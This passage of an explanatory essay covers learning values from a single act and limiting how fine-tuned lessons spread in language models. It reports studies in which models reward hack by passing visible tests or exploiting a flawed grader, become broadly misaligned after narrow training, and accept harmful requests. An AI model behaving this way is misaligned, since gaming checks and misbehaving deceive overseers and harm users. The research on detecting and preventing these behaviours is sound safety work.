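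Most of this gain came from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations given after a request that named a feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. In practice, though, the robot has reason to use the weighting only if it knows what the person was attending to, and it knows that because it asked. People who had only watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature was the problem.

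The study didn't test whether the robot could find the right question, because the researchers always had it name the feature that was actually neglected. Naming the feature also didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred being told the feature, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred the plain request.

An AI that has seen only Maya's wallet can't use this signal. With n = 1, the formula divides zero by zero, and every detail of the act looks consistent because there is no other act to compare it with. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first name an uncertain feature and ask whether it matters. That question would work after a single act, but the AI would need another way to choose the feature.

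### Refining a first guess

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) had already presented a method that starts from one demonstration. The learner watches someone arrange shapes on a screen, then must reach the same goal from different starting positions. If the person puts a triangle between a circle and a square, the goal might involve both of the other shapes or only one, and it might concern distance, direction or both.

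The learner begins with a reward function in which the relationship between every pair of shapes matters. It then repeatedly proposes a simpler goal, for example one that ignores the square, or one in which the triangle must be near the circle but can be on any side of it. To test each proposal, it looks for an arrangement s that scores well under the new reward function and badly under the old one:

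maximise R_new(s) − λ R_old(s),

where λ sets how much the old score counts. It moves the shapes into that arrangement and asks whether the result is acceptable. If the person says yes, it adopts the new goal. If they say no, it keeps the old one and puts the shapes back. The learner thus starts with something close to a conservative concept and widens it only with permission. For Maya, the equivalent would be to start with "return wallets to poor owners in person", then ask whether it would also be right to return one to a rich owner.

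The researchers first tested the method on eight tasks, with a program answering the questions. The reward function learned from the demonstration alone failed in new environments, but the questions improved it greatly. Random questions did not produce a goal that carried over to new environments, so the improvement depended on choosing the questions well. Three people then answered 30 questions each on a ninth task. The learner correctly inferred that only two circles mattered and they had to be a certain distance apart in any direction.

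Each question took about a minute because the learner had to retrain, so learning this simple goal took about half an hour. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 with four objects to 45 with ten. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest ruling out unlikely pairs in advance, or having the person describe the task in words as well as demonstrating it.

### What an answer is worth

The value of a question depends on how much the answer would improve the AI's action. Without asking, the AI would return the second wallet, which has a regret of 2 if Maya holds N. A reliable answer would remove that regret, so it is worth 2 times the probability of N.

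| | Equal priors | Priors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of N after the act | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Most that an answer is worth | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Similar wallets needed to justify a cost of 1 | 2 | 4 |

Asking loses the AI 1 point in this example, so an AI that minimises expected regret wouldn't ask about one wallet under either prior. If Maya's answer also settled later cases, asking would be worthwhile with equal priors if the AI expected to find two such wallets. With the better-informed prior it would need to expect four, because it is already fairly sure that she cares about property. An AI using the worst-case rule would ask about a single wallet even if asking lost it up to 2 points, since that is the greatest regret it could have from returning the wallet.

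The AI doesn't need to know whether Maya holds P or G to decide what to do with this wallet, because both lead to the same action. It can ask her, "Should the owner get this back, even though the woman over there needs it more?" Her answer would be as useful here as a full account of her values, and the question is much easier to answer. Asking for the full account is more useful only if the AI expects cases where P and G lead to different actions.

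These figures hold only if her answer is sure to be right. If she says whether she holds N and is right 90% of the time, whichever value she holds, her answer is worth only 0.32 with equal priors. If she is right less than about 83% of the time, it is worth nothing, because giving away the stranger's money would be so bad under P that the AI should return the wallet whatever she says.

A leading question can easily make an answer that unreliable. Suppose the AI asks, "You'd rather the poor woman had the money, wouldn't you?" Maya says yes if she holds N, but if she holds P or G, she might still say yes to be agreeable. If she does this more than about 21% of the time, an AI that acts on her answer will do worse on average than one that never asks. A question that leads her towards returning the wallet is less dangerous. The AI might miss that she holds N, but it wouldn't give away the stranger's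 money because she was being polite.

Even a neutral question changes what people do. When Merker and colleagues had the robot name a feature, people's demonstrations varied more in the features it hadn't named, probably because people were paying less attention to those. The researchers' method allows for this by giving the unnamed features less weight. An AI that didn't allow for it might conclude that the person had stopped caring about those features.

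People may also be unable to say what they value. Soares asks how a system could learn to act as intended when its operators have poor insight into their own goals. They may find it easier to judge specific cases, as the people arranging shapes did, than to describe a general value. But those people already knew the goal they were checking, and the people teaching the robot arm had been told all four of its objectives. Neither experiment shows how well questions work when people are unsure what they value.

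If Maya is unsure, she might answer the same question differently on different days. Li and colleagues give a limit for the number of observations needed to estimate a probability from varying yes-or-no answers:

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The AI would need 185 independent answers from Maya, by this formula, to estimate how often she would say "return it" to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. That is too many to ask of anyone about a wallet. If she can't decide, the AI should return the wallet to the stranger, as it would if it couldn't reach her.

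## Stopping one lesson from spreading through a language model

If Maya says the rich stranger should get his wallet back, an AI with an explicit list of values can cross N off and leave the rest unchanged. A language model fine-tuned on her answer has no such list. Training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other topics, so a lesson about wallets could change how it answers questions about tax or gardening.

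Most of the evidence on how a lesson spreads comes from training models on many examples of one narrow kind rather than a single one. The main experiments on harmful lessons use 5,400 or 6,000 examples each. They show how far a lesson can spread once a model has learned it thoroughly, and one example would probably have a much weaker effect. Some research starts from a single correction, but a program then turns it into many training examples.

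### One sentence of feedback

A user might tell a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss, or to answer specific Python questions with only code and no explanations. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found that a model with such feedback in its prompt often applies it elsewhere, even when the prompt says to use it only where relevant. Their remedy, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), trains the model on cases where the feedback applies and cases where it doesn't.

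1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, lists categories of prompts where the feedback could apply, such as questions about data structures.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a simple queue in Python. It also writes near-scope prompts, which look similar but call for a normal answer, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for a certain kind of work. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection, such as when the Haitian revolution began.
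3. The model that received the feedback answers all the prompts as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer the revised answers for in-scope prompts and to keep its original answers for the rest.

The last step minimises

L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope).

For a prompt x with revised answer y⁺ and original answer y⁻, the first term is

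−log σ( log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model being trained, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The term shrinks as the model comes to favour the revised answer more than it did before training. The other two terms use the same formula as behaviour cloning, except that the model copies its own earlier answers. λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves those answers.

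Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO with a small model, Mistral-7B, on 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. For each piece, they had 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated prompts, and they set aside about a fifth of the prompts for testing. The in-scope score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the old ones. The out-of-scope score averages the size of any change, in either direction, on near-scope and unrelated prompts, so the ideal score is 0.

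| Method | In-scope improvement | Out-of-scope change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Copying the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Copying the revised answers, and the original ones out of scope | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

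A model trained with C3PO followed the feedback somewhat less than a model with the feedback in its prompt, but its behaviour changed far less where the feedback didn't apply. The restraint has to be fairly loose, because making the model match its original probabilities for every word out of scope meant it learned the in-scope lesson much less well. In ten pairs of separately trained lessons, adding the two sets of weight changes together worked about as well as using each alone.

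GPT-4 decides where the feedback applies. This is easy when the feedback mentions emails to a boss, but Maya's act doesn't state where its lesson applies. If GPT-4 took her lesson to be about poor owners, C3PO would train the model to treat rich owners' wallets as it did before. The test might miss this mistake, because GPT-4 also wrote many of the test prompts and scored most of the answers.

A more recent method restricts a lesson to the context in which the model learned it, without requiring a list of cases that should stay unchanged. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) define a context by its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. They trained small models to mention goblins, inspired by an OpenAI chatbot that learned the habit in one persona and then showed it in other conversations. They also trained models to pass the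 visible tests on programming tasks without solving the problem, a form of *reward hacking*.

Persona-preserving regularisation penalises changes to the answers the model gives when it has no added system prompt. During training, the system prompt contained only the statement that the model was a helpful assistant.

| Qwen3-4B | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goblins, no penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% |
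| Goblins, with the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Reward hacking, no penalty | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking, with the penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |

The penalty applied in one context but limited the lesson's effect in many others. However, contexts with different system prompts are easier to separate than situations that differ in meaning. An AI working for Maya would probably have the same system prompt whether it found the rich stranger's wallet or a poor woman's.

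### How a narrow lesson can make a model broadly worse

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a language model develops after training on one narrow kind of bad example. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

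The lesson spread beyond code even though, by the size principle, thousands of examples that all concern code should favour a narrow rule about code. The same researchers found a clue to the cause when they presented the flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model still learned to produce nearly the same code, but the examples no longer suggested that whoever wrote it meant harm.

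Nadaf describes two possible explanations. One is that bad examples are evidence about their author, much as returning a wallet is evidence about Maya. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a client's code probably behaves badly in other ways, so training on that code changes the model's representation of the speaker, which affects its answers on every topic. The security course gives the code an innocent explanation, just as a closed desk would explain why Maya approached the owner. The other explanation is that training on the narrow task changes weights that happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

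Training examples don't have to be dangerous to cause emergent misalignment. Researchers have produced it with unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, regardless of what the new examples suggest about their author.

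### A shared persona, or closeness to the training data

Nadaf looked for the model's representation of the speaker before any harmful training. At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-14B, the model Nadaf studied. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after one that called the speaker carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in its numbers came from the model's representation of the speaker.

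Repeating this for many responses gave a few directions in which the numbers tended to shift, together called a *persona subspace*. The subspaces from four unrelated domains had an average overlap score of 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice in a narrow domain while removing the subspace from its internal activity at every step.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
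|---|---:|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Removing the persona subspace during training | 0.0% |
| Removing a random subspace during training | 27.5% |
| Adding the persona subspace to the untrained model, at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

These results are evidence that the subspace causes the behaviour, because removing it prevented the behaviour and adding it produced the behaviour. But removing it also lowered the model's score for following the narrow lesson from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to portray any bad character. The scores for the behaviour and the narrow lesson both depend on how aligned the answers are, so anything that makes every answer safer would lower both.

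Other measurements support the explanation less clearly. The first training step on flawed code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code framed as education. But after 375 steps, the educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the other versions. This reverses the original finding, though the rates were low and all the results come from one model.

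*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harm spreads mainly to prompts that the model already represented as similar to the training data, and rejects the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. The paper's datasets include the original set of flawed code and three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports.

To test this, the researchers averaged the original model's internal numbers across the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 new prompts lay from that average. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as distance grew. For the models before harmful training, the correlation was only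 −0.07.

This is strong evidence of a pattern, but the figure makes individual predictions look more accurate than they are. The researchers grouped prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which hides much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the layer with the highest correlation, although the pattern held across many layers. For the advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room for harmful answers. They found no strong link between closeness and open-endedness for the flawed code.

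Li and colleagues then rewrote the same lessons in different formats. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into a function that returned the advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than versions that resembled ordinary requests for advice, and changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If the model had only inferred how bad the author was, the format should have mattered less.

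Researchers have also questioned whether different bad lessons push a model in a common direction. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and flawed code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on that advice lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the flawed-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

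When models were prompted to be evil, by contrast, their answers were on average hardly related to distance from the training data. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion about personas from the average.

### What would decide between the explanations

Both findings could be true if a model adopts a persona more strongly for some prompts than for others. Nadaf studied a subspace found before harmful training, whereas Li and colleagues compared directions that appeared after it. They also found the biggest differences between advice and code, while Nadaf's removal experiment used a model trained to give bad advice.

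A decisive experiment would remove the persona subspace while training several models on both kinds of data, then measure how often they give harmful answers to prompts ranging from similar to the training data to very different from it. If a shared persona causes the misalignment, removing the subspace should prevent it across both kinds of data and the full range of prompts. If removal works only for advice, the subspace doesn't explain the misalignment in general.

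Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is to compare the removal with removing a random subspace that carries as much of the model's normal activity as the one removed, which Nadaf did not do. The other is to test separately whether the model can still portray a reckless character when asked. The explanation based on closeness also needs a causal test. Researchers could write versions of the same bad lesson that lie close to different groups of prompts, and see whether the harm shifts to the group each version is close to. The format experiment partly tests this.

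Evidence suggests that the starting model and the training data both matter. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The activity explained 20% to 50% of the variation. Scores on the same question also differed noticeably between harmful datasets, so the starting model did not determine everything.

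In experiments by Zhao and colleagues on 120 fine-tuned models, a lesson spread less when the model's internal activity in the training context was further from its activity in the default one. The correlation between this distance and how little the lesson spread averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Making one context more like the default caused lessons later taught in it to spread more. For reward hacking, the gap between the training context and others fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. This supports the idea of a shared default persona, but the experiments tested spread between system prompts, not between topics.

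### Defences during training and what they cost

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to prevent broad misalignment while still letting them teach the models unusual things. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to do this. They trained models on four sets of 5,400 bad examples, covering code, law, medicine and security.

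A *KL penalty* discourages the model from changing the probabilities it gives to possible words. LDIFS similarly penalises changes to its internal activations. A *persona vector* can be calculated as the difference between the model's activations when it gives evil answers and when it gives helpful ones. This vector is added during training and left out afterwards. Because it already pushes the model towards evil answers, training is less likely to build the same tendency into the weights.

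*Inoculation prompting* serves the same purpose but uses the system prompt. During training, researchers include an instruction there that the model is evil and malicious, and they remove it afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way by default.

*Interleaving* mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training data. An improved version, Interleaving++, chooses examples that an aligned model finds likely but misaligned models find unlikely. Each example gets the score

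(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L is the average loss on the words of the answer, and ε stops very small losses from dominating. The misaligned models come from other domains, so the method doesn't need a misaligned version of the model in training. It also leaves out refusals, because adding many of them made answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four datasets. The narrow rate is the share of answers in the training domain that showed the bad behaviour. In this experiment, a high narrow rate means the defence let the model learn the behaviour it was trained on.

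| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow rate | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, 5% extra data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving++, 5% extra data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

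Interleaving++ gives the best balance here because it nearly eliminates broad misalignment and preserves the narrow lesson. Persona vectors reduce broad misalignment slightly more but lose more than a third of the lesson. Each defence had only one run per dataset, so small differences mean little.

The same study also tested harmless lessons. In one, the model had to learn arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, but with the KL penalty the model got at most 1% right. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. The penalty may therefore do the most harm when a lesson contradicts what the model already does, as a correction often must.

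Persona vectors kept a smaller model from improving when the researchers trained it on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defence, but with a persona vector it ended at 66.0% or 38.3%, depending on the vector's strength. Interleaving and inoculation prompting let the model learn normally.

Zhao and colleagues found a different result for inoculation prompting when the model could earn rewards by cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted a test function the model had written itself. The table shows the results under the system prompt used for most training runs.

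| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the cheating but also most of the improvement. Persona-preserving regularisation stopped the cheating with little apparent loss of accuracy, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. It worked even in the training context, where it had allowed goblins and cheating in the earlier experiments. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the model learns. Reinforcement learning can reward cheating only if the model tries it, and the penalty makes it less likely to try. When the training examples contain the behaviour, the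 model learns it directly.

Fixing a model after training seems harder. In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona subspace only after training, while the model answered questions, eliminated 36% of its misalignment. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights failed. After one edit, adding the persona direction back brought out the behaviour at the same dose as before the edit.

The details of a defence can also reverse its effect. Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the weights changing to compensate for the steering. The persona vectors method steers the model towards the bad trait during training, so that the same kind of compensation prevents misalignment.

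These defences limit how far a lesson spreads but do not identify the value it was meant to teach. Model spec midtraining addresses that problem by explaining the reasons to the model before it sees the examples. A developer teaching Maya's lesson might need both, because a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that training will leave other behaviour unchanged.

### When a lesson should spread

OpenAI researchers have tested whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour can. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, they added a small number of realistic conversations to a model's normal reinforcement learning. These conversations tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being, in fields including education, law and engineering.

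The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered topics including deception, flattery, reward hacking and health. Training on health conversations alone also reduced problems such as reward hacking, and training without health or science data still improved results on health. The traits were also harder to remove with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning, and the model followed helpful instructions as well as before.

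These are OpenAI's results for its own method, and they don't show that one good example would have the same effect. But they do show why a developer has to compare the spread with what the person wants, rather than simply minimise it. A model that learned to be truthful only about health would score well on a measure of narrowness but would have learned too little.

Truthfulness is useful in almost every conversation, so a developer can safely let it spread widely, but Maya's lesson applies in fewer situations. If she holds P, the model should extend it from wallets to borrowed books, but shouldn't refuse to recommend giving to charity because of it. A defence that blocks both would prevent overgeneralisation, but would also discard much of what she meant to teach.

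### Testing for spread

A developer can test whether a lesson has spread too far by using pairs of prompts that differ in whether the lesson applies. If Maya has confirmed that things people find should go back to their owners, one prompt might describe a coat left on a train and the other a coat left outside a house with a sign saying "free". The trained model should return the first coat but not the second. In another pair, a rich owner could want her wallet back in one prompt and have told a poor passer-by to keep it in the other.

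The developer should give the model the same prompts before and after training, because it may already have answered some of them badly. Answers to prompts the lesson covers should improve, and other answers should usually stay the same. For these other answers, the average size of the changes, whether for better or worse, is more informative than the average change, because improvements and failures can cancel out. Answers from an unchanged model can also differ by chance, and the developer can measure this variation by running the original model twice on the same prompts.

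The wording of the prompts also matters. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight test questions, which hardly changed their meaning. The average evil score for the same question then varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Their distance measure did not reliably predict these changes, and it did no better when they paraphrased the questions. A test that asks each question in only one way can therefore miss a serious problem.

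Developers also need to test the model in different contexts. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. An instruction to refuse such requests then reduced its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, whereas before this training the same instruction had kept the rate at zero. Nadaf reports that a tendency that seemed gone can return when a prompt resembles the training context. At least some tests should therefore repeat the original system prompt or imitate the format of the training examples.

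### Forecasting spread

Predicting the spread from how well the model has learned its narrow lesson would take less work. Zhang and colleagues found that models with lower loss on harmful training data usually became more broadly misaligned. They tried different learning schedules for one dataset, and none taught the model the lesson equally well with much less misalignment.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more precise relationship. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively, varying the number of examples and other settings. They then compared how often each model did this in the training domain and in another domain. The two rates, p_in and p_out, approximately followed

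Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The slope β shows how quickly the behaviour becomes more common in the other domain as the model learns the lesson, and α sets the starting level. Each pair of domains has its own line.

For most pairs, the same line fitted all five models fairly well. The researchers tested this by fitting the line to four models and predicting the behaviour of the fifth. In the median case, the line explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Some models were exceptions. When the models were trained on extreme sports data and tested on medicine, one had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

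Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so it reduced the spread by making the model learn less. Training only the last few layers could change the line's slope. When models trained on unsafe medical advice were tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if the researchers had trained the first three layers and 0.37 if they had trained the last three.

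If both lines have α = −0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time gives unsafe do-it-yourself advice 79% of the time with the steeper slope and 60% with the shallower one. If it gives unsafe medical advice only 16% of the time, the shallower slope is worse, at 19% compared with 13% for the steeper one. Training the last layers therefore helps only once the model has learned the behaviour well. It made little difference for flattery, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

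Such a forecast can reduce the number of tests, but someone must first measure both domains in other models to find the line. It also assumes the models are learning the same trait. A model that learned P from Maya and one that learned N could have the same score in the training domain, and so the same forecast. The developer would still have to test them on a rich owner's wallet.
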